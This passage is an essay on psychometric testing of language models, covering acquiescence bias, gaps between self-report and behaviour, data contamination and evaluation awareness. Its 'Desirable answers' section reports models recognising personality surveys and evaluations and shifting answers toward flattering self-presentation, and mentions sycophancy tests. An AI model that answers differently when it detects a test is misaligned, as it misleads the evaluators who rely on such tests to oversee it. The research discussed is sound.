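Researchers should save the raw outputs so they can check how often their program failed to read a model's verdict. Yang and colleagues didn't have them for an experiment in which pairs of models debated their verdicts and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. Their program had counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A without recording how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

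If the scorers fail the test, people must score the remaining answers or the researchers must give up the comparison. Trying new prompts on the same 275 answers until one passes would use the final test for development. A company may update a scorer halfway through the study, sometimes without changing its name. The researchers should then have the new version score the 275 answers again and, if its errors differ from the old version's, use it to rescore all 1,000.

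## Does a reliable score describe the model that was tested?

Even a perfect scorer would determine only whether an answer earns its points. Whether those points mean the same for a language model as for a person is a separate question about the test. The evidence that the Strange Stories measure theory of mind comes from children. A model could explain Helen's white lie and correctly receive 2 points because its training data included the story, or many discussions of white lies, and still misjudge what a user wants from it.

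Most of the evidence on this question comes from questionnaires. They are useful here because they are scored with a lookup table, so if the results mean little, scoring errors can't be the cause.

### Telling a trait from a habit

Suppose a respondent rates their agreement with two statements, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreeing with the first raises the neuroticism score, and agreeing with the second lowers it. An anxious person might answer 4 and 2, while someone who habitually ticks 4 would answer 4 and 4.

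Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use this difference to separate the two influences. The trait pushes answers to oppositely worded items in opposite directions, while the habit pushes them all the same way. If F is the average answer to items like the first and R the average answer to items like the second, then on a scale with a midpoint of 3:

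trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

habit = (F + R)/2 − 3

| | F | R | Trait | Habit | Neuroticism from the first kind of item alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Respondent that always ticks 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 4 |

In a group whose members differ mainly in the trait, respondents with a high F have a low R, so the correlation between F and R is negative. If they differ mainly in their habits, the correlation is positive. The share of the differences that comes from habit is (1 + correlation)/2.

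Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. The correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for the people, so habit accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between them. They ranged from +0.61 to +0.81 for the models, so habit accounted for 81% to 90%. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the models' correlations were still clearly positive without them.

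Such habits can make a test look reliable. Across 29 measures of personality and risk-taking, the models' answers were less consistent on measures with more oppositely worded items (r = −0.95). Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 on measures with few or no such items, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. Consistency fell to about zero on measures that balanced the two kinds of wording. Choices between gambles were no better than questionnaires, because a model may choose the option labelled B whatever it pays.

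The 81% to 90% figure describes differences between models. If training had made all 56 equally agreeable, habit would explain every remaining difference even though the trait scores were right. The sample is also mostly open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude that have since been replaced, had weaker habits. Their habits were about as strong as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as strong on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion about the systems most people use.

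*MindShift* (2025) defends the use of a human questionnaire, the MMPI, on language models. When a prompt gave large models a particular disposition, the relevant scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the models understood the items. But it doesn't show that the scores describe the models themselves, just as an actor's answers in the role of a depressed character wouldn't show that the actor is depressed.

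### Do the scores predict behaviour?

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with what the models did. For sexism, they counted stereotyped words in reference letters the models wrote for men and women. For racism, they compared the neighbourhoods that each model recommended to Black and white users moving to the same city. For morality, they asked the models for advice on dilemmas and had GPT-4o judge whether the advice upheld a given value. GPT-4o's verdicts matched human ones on 88 of 100 sampled answers.

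The tests passed some of the usual checks. Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers reworded the items. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), and those that endorsed fairness more tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37), as theory predicts. Answers were less consistent when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

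The test scores did not predict the models' behaviour, with weak or negative correlations for all three subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but filled reference letters for women with phrases like "warm and generous spirit". Within model families, larger models tended to look less racist on the test but show more bias in their housing recommendations. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or race make the models cautious, while a request for a reference letter does not.

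With so few models, a correlation below about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance, so none of these figures is precise, including the encouraging ones. Counting words is also a crude measure of sexism. Still, a test meant to replace observing behaviour needs to correlate clearly and positively with that behaviour, and none of the three did.

Reliable scores may fail to describe a model because the questions were written for people. To address this, Juan Manuel Contreras wrote 300 items about chatbot behavior, such as refusing harmless requests, for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The answers formed five scales with alphas of at least 0.93, but the scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the same models' replies. The verbosity scale had the highest correlation, 0.40, but it hardly predicted how many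 words a model wrote (0.12).

On "responsiveness", one of the five scales, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with ratings by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (all since replaced), but at 0.18 with human ratings. Anyone who had checked the questionnaire only against model scorers would have thought it worked on this scale. The difference between the two correlations is only just statistically significant, so the result needs to be replicated.

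Self-descriptions predict a model's behaviour better when they concern one specific behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a task, such as how carefully they meant to play a card game, and then gave them the task. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions). Big Five scores did not predict the models' behaviour.

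When the questions and the task came in separate conversations, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty and from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models' sycophancy in one arrangement was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other (−0.02), so there was no stable tendency for a questionnaire to detect. These correlations compare runs of the same model under different settings, so they don't show whether the questions could distinguish a sycophantic model from a frank one.

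### What users notice

Another way to check a chatbot's test scores is to compare them with ratings from people who have talked to it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o. They gave each one personality instructions, such as to be "extremely kind", and one of five jobs, such as planning a trip. Each chatbot filled in three Big Five questionnaires. Then 500 people each worked with one chatbot and rated its personality.

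The three questionnaires agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.85. Their scores correlated less with users' ratings, at 0.58 for agreeableness and below 0.50 for the other traits, and were only weakly related to how good users found the interaction. A chatbot whose instructions call it kind can repeat this on any questionnaire, which explains the close agreement. Whether users notice a personality setting depends on the trait and the chatbot's job. Users rated job interviewers 4.20 out of 5 when agreeableness was set high and 1.57 when it was set low. For chatbots offering emotional support, the ratings were 3.93 with conscientiousness set high and 3.97 with it set low.

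Some of the disagreement must come from the users' ratings. Each chatbot had a single rater, who answered three questions per trait, and noise in such ratings would lower the correlation even if the questionnaire were perfect. But the result for agreeableness shows that a single user can detect a trait when the conversation brings it out.

### The case for open-ended tests

People mostly ask chatbots for letters, advice and stories, so an open-ended test is closer to ordinary use than one with fixed answer choices. It also keeps a model's preference for the number 4 or the letter B from affecting its answers. The format clearly matters. Mixtral 8x7B rated itself low on extraversion but wrote an outgoing reply to the party scenario, and interviews worked better than questionnaires for the agents in *InCharacter*.

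Habits can still affect the scores in other ways, however. A model may give every story a wholesome ending, and a lenient scorer favors higher ratings. All eight SCORS-G dimensions run from less to more mature, so either habit could raise the whole profile, and there are no oppositely worded items to expose it.

### Respondents that know the test

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined what 21 models knew about four published questionnaires. GPT-5, since replaced, supplied the missing key word of an item 79% of the time. When told to aim for a particular score, it missed by 0.1 points on average, whereas random answers would miss by about two. Nearly all the models could name the trait behind an item, but this is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model could guess that "talkative" refers to extraversion without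 having seen the test. When asked to recite items, the average model came no closer to the wording than a short definition of the trait would. Mainly the strongest models seem to know the tests in detail.

Material from open-ended tests may also be in a model's training data. The rubric for the Strange Stories has been in print since 2009, and the GenPT researchers found that Gemini recognised an old picture card. A researcher could measure how much this exposure raises a model's score by writing new stories, testing them on people to confirm that they are as hard as the old ones, and measuring how far the model's score drops.

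### Desirable answers

A model can also recognise that it is taking a test without knowing which one. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell more than 90% of the time that the questions came from a personality survey. GPT-4, now long out of date, averaged 3.25 for conscientiousness when each question came in its own conversation and 4.20 when it saw 20 at once. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, its answers moved towards the desirable end by 1.2 standard deviations of the human scores.

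Rewording all the items in the opposite direction only halved the shift. Meyer and colleagues' formula would not reveal the shift either, because a model that presents itself as calm denies worrying and claims to stay calm, and the formula counts this pattern as a trait. Salecha and colleagues found the least distortion when they asked each question in a new conversation. Meyer and colleagues gave their main questionnaire this way, which may be why the models they tested scored near the midpoint on every trait.

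Newer models are better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of evaluations and of ordinary use. The models distinguished the two with AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6, since replaced, did best. The researchers asked the models directly, so the figures don't show how often models consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or whether doing so changes their answers. That possibility has already affected safety testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model too often referred to being tested.

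Questionnaires can limit socially desirable answers by making the respondent choose between equally flattering statements, as in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026). Storytelling tests have no such control. The low aggression ratings in Dzega and colleagues' study may reflect avoidance of hostile content, but the pictures also played a part. The two pictures with the lowest overall scores show a figure huddled on the floor near a gun and a silhouette against a bright window, and people also score lower on these. Asking for the same story once as a psychological test and once as a magazine commission would show how much the testing context affects the ratings.

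### Good writing

Dzega and colleagues link the higher scores of larger, newer models to richer and more coherent narratives. This explanation is plausible, and it undermines reading the scores as personality, because the scale may partly measure how well the models write. In people, ratings for the complexity of characters and the understanding of social causes correlate with intelligence tests, and these are two of the three dimensions on which the models scored highest.

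### Evidence for a trait

A researcher who wants to claim that some models are more considerate than others should get a similar ranking from different kinds of test with different scorers, for example picture stories and interviews about everyday conflicts. Repeating one test or giving several questionnaires in the same format is not enough. In Contreras's study, even agree-or-disagree statements and multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies produced unrelated rankings of the models.

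The scores should also predict behaviour in another setting, such as how the models reply to upset users in new conversations, as rated by people who don't know the test results. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a correlation of 0.40 takes about 50 models, twice as many as in that study, and models from the same developer are not fully independent cases.

Finally, the prediction has to hold among models that write equally well. If T is the test score, B the behaviour and W an independent measure of writing ability, the correlation that remains after controlling for writing is:

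r(T,B given W) = (r(T,B) − r(T,W) × r(B,W)) / √((1 − r(T,W)²) × (1 − r(B,W)²))

Suppose test scores and behaviour correlate at 0.50. If both also correlate with writing ability at 0.70, controlling for writing ability reduces the correlation to 0.02, so the test adds little to what writing ability already predicts about behaviour. If both correlate with writing ability at only 0.30, the correlation falls only to 0.45. A more direct check is to have people retell each story in plain prose, keeping the events and motives, and then score the retelling. If the original score reflected considerateness rather than writing quality, a considerate story should keep most of its points.
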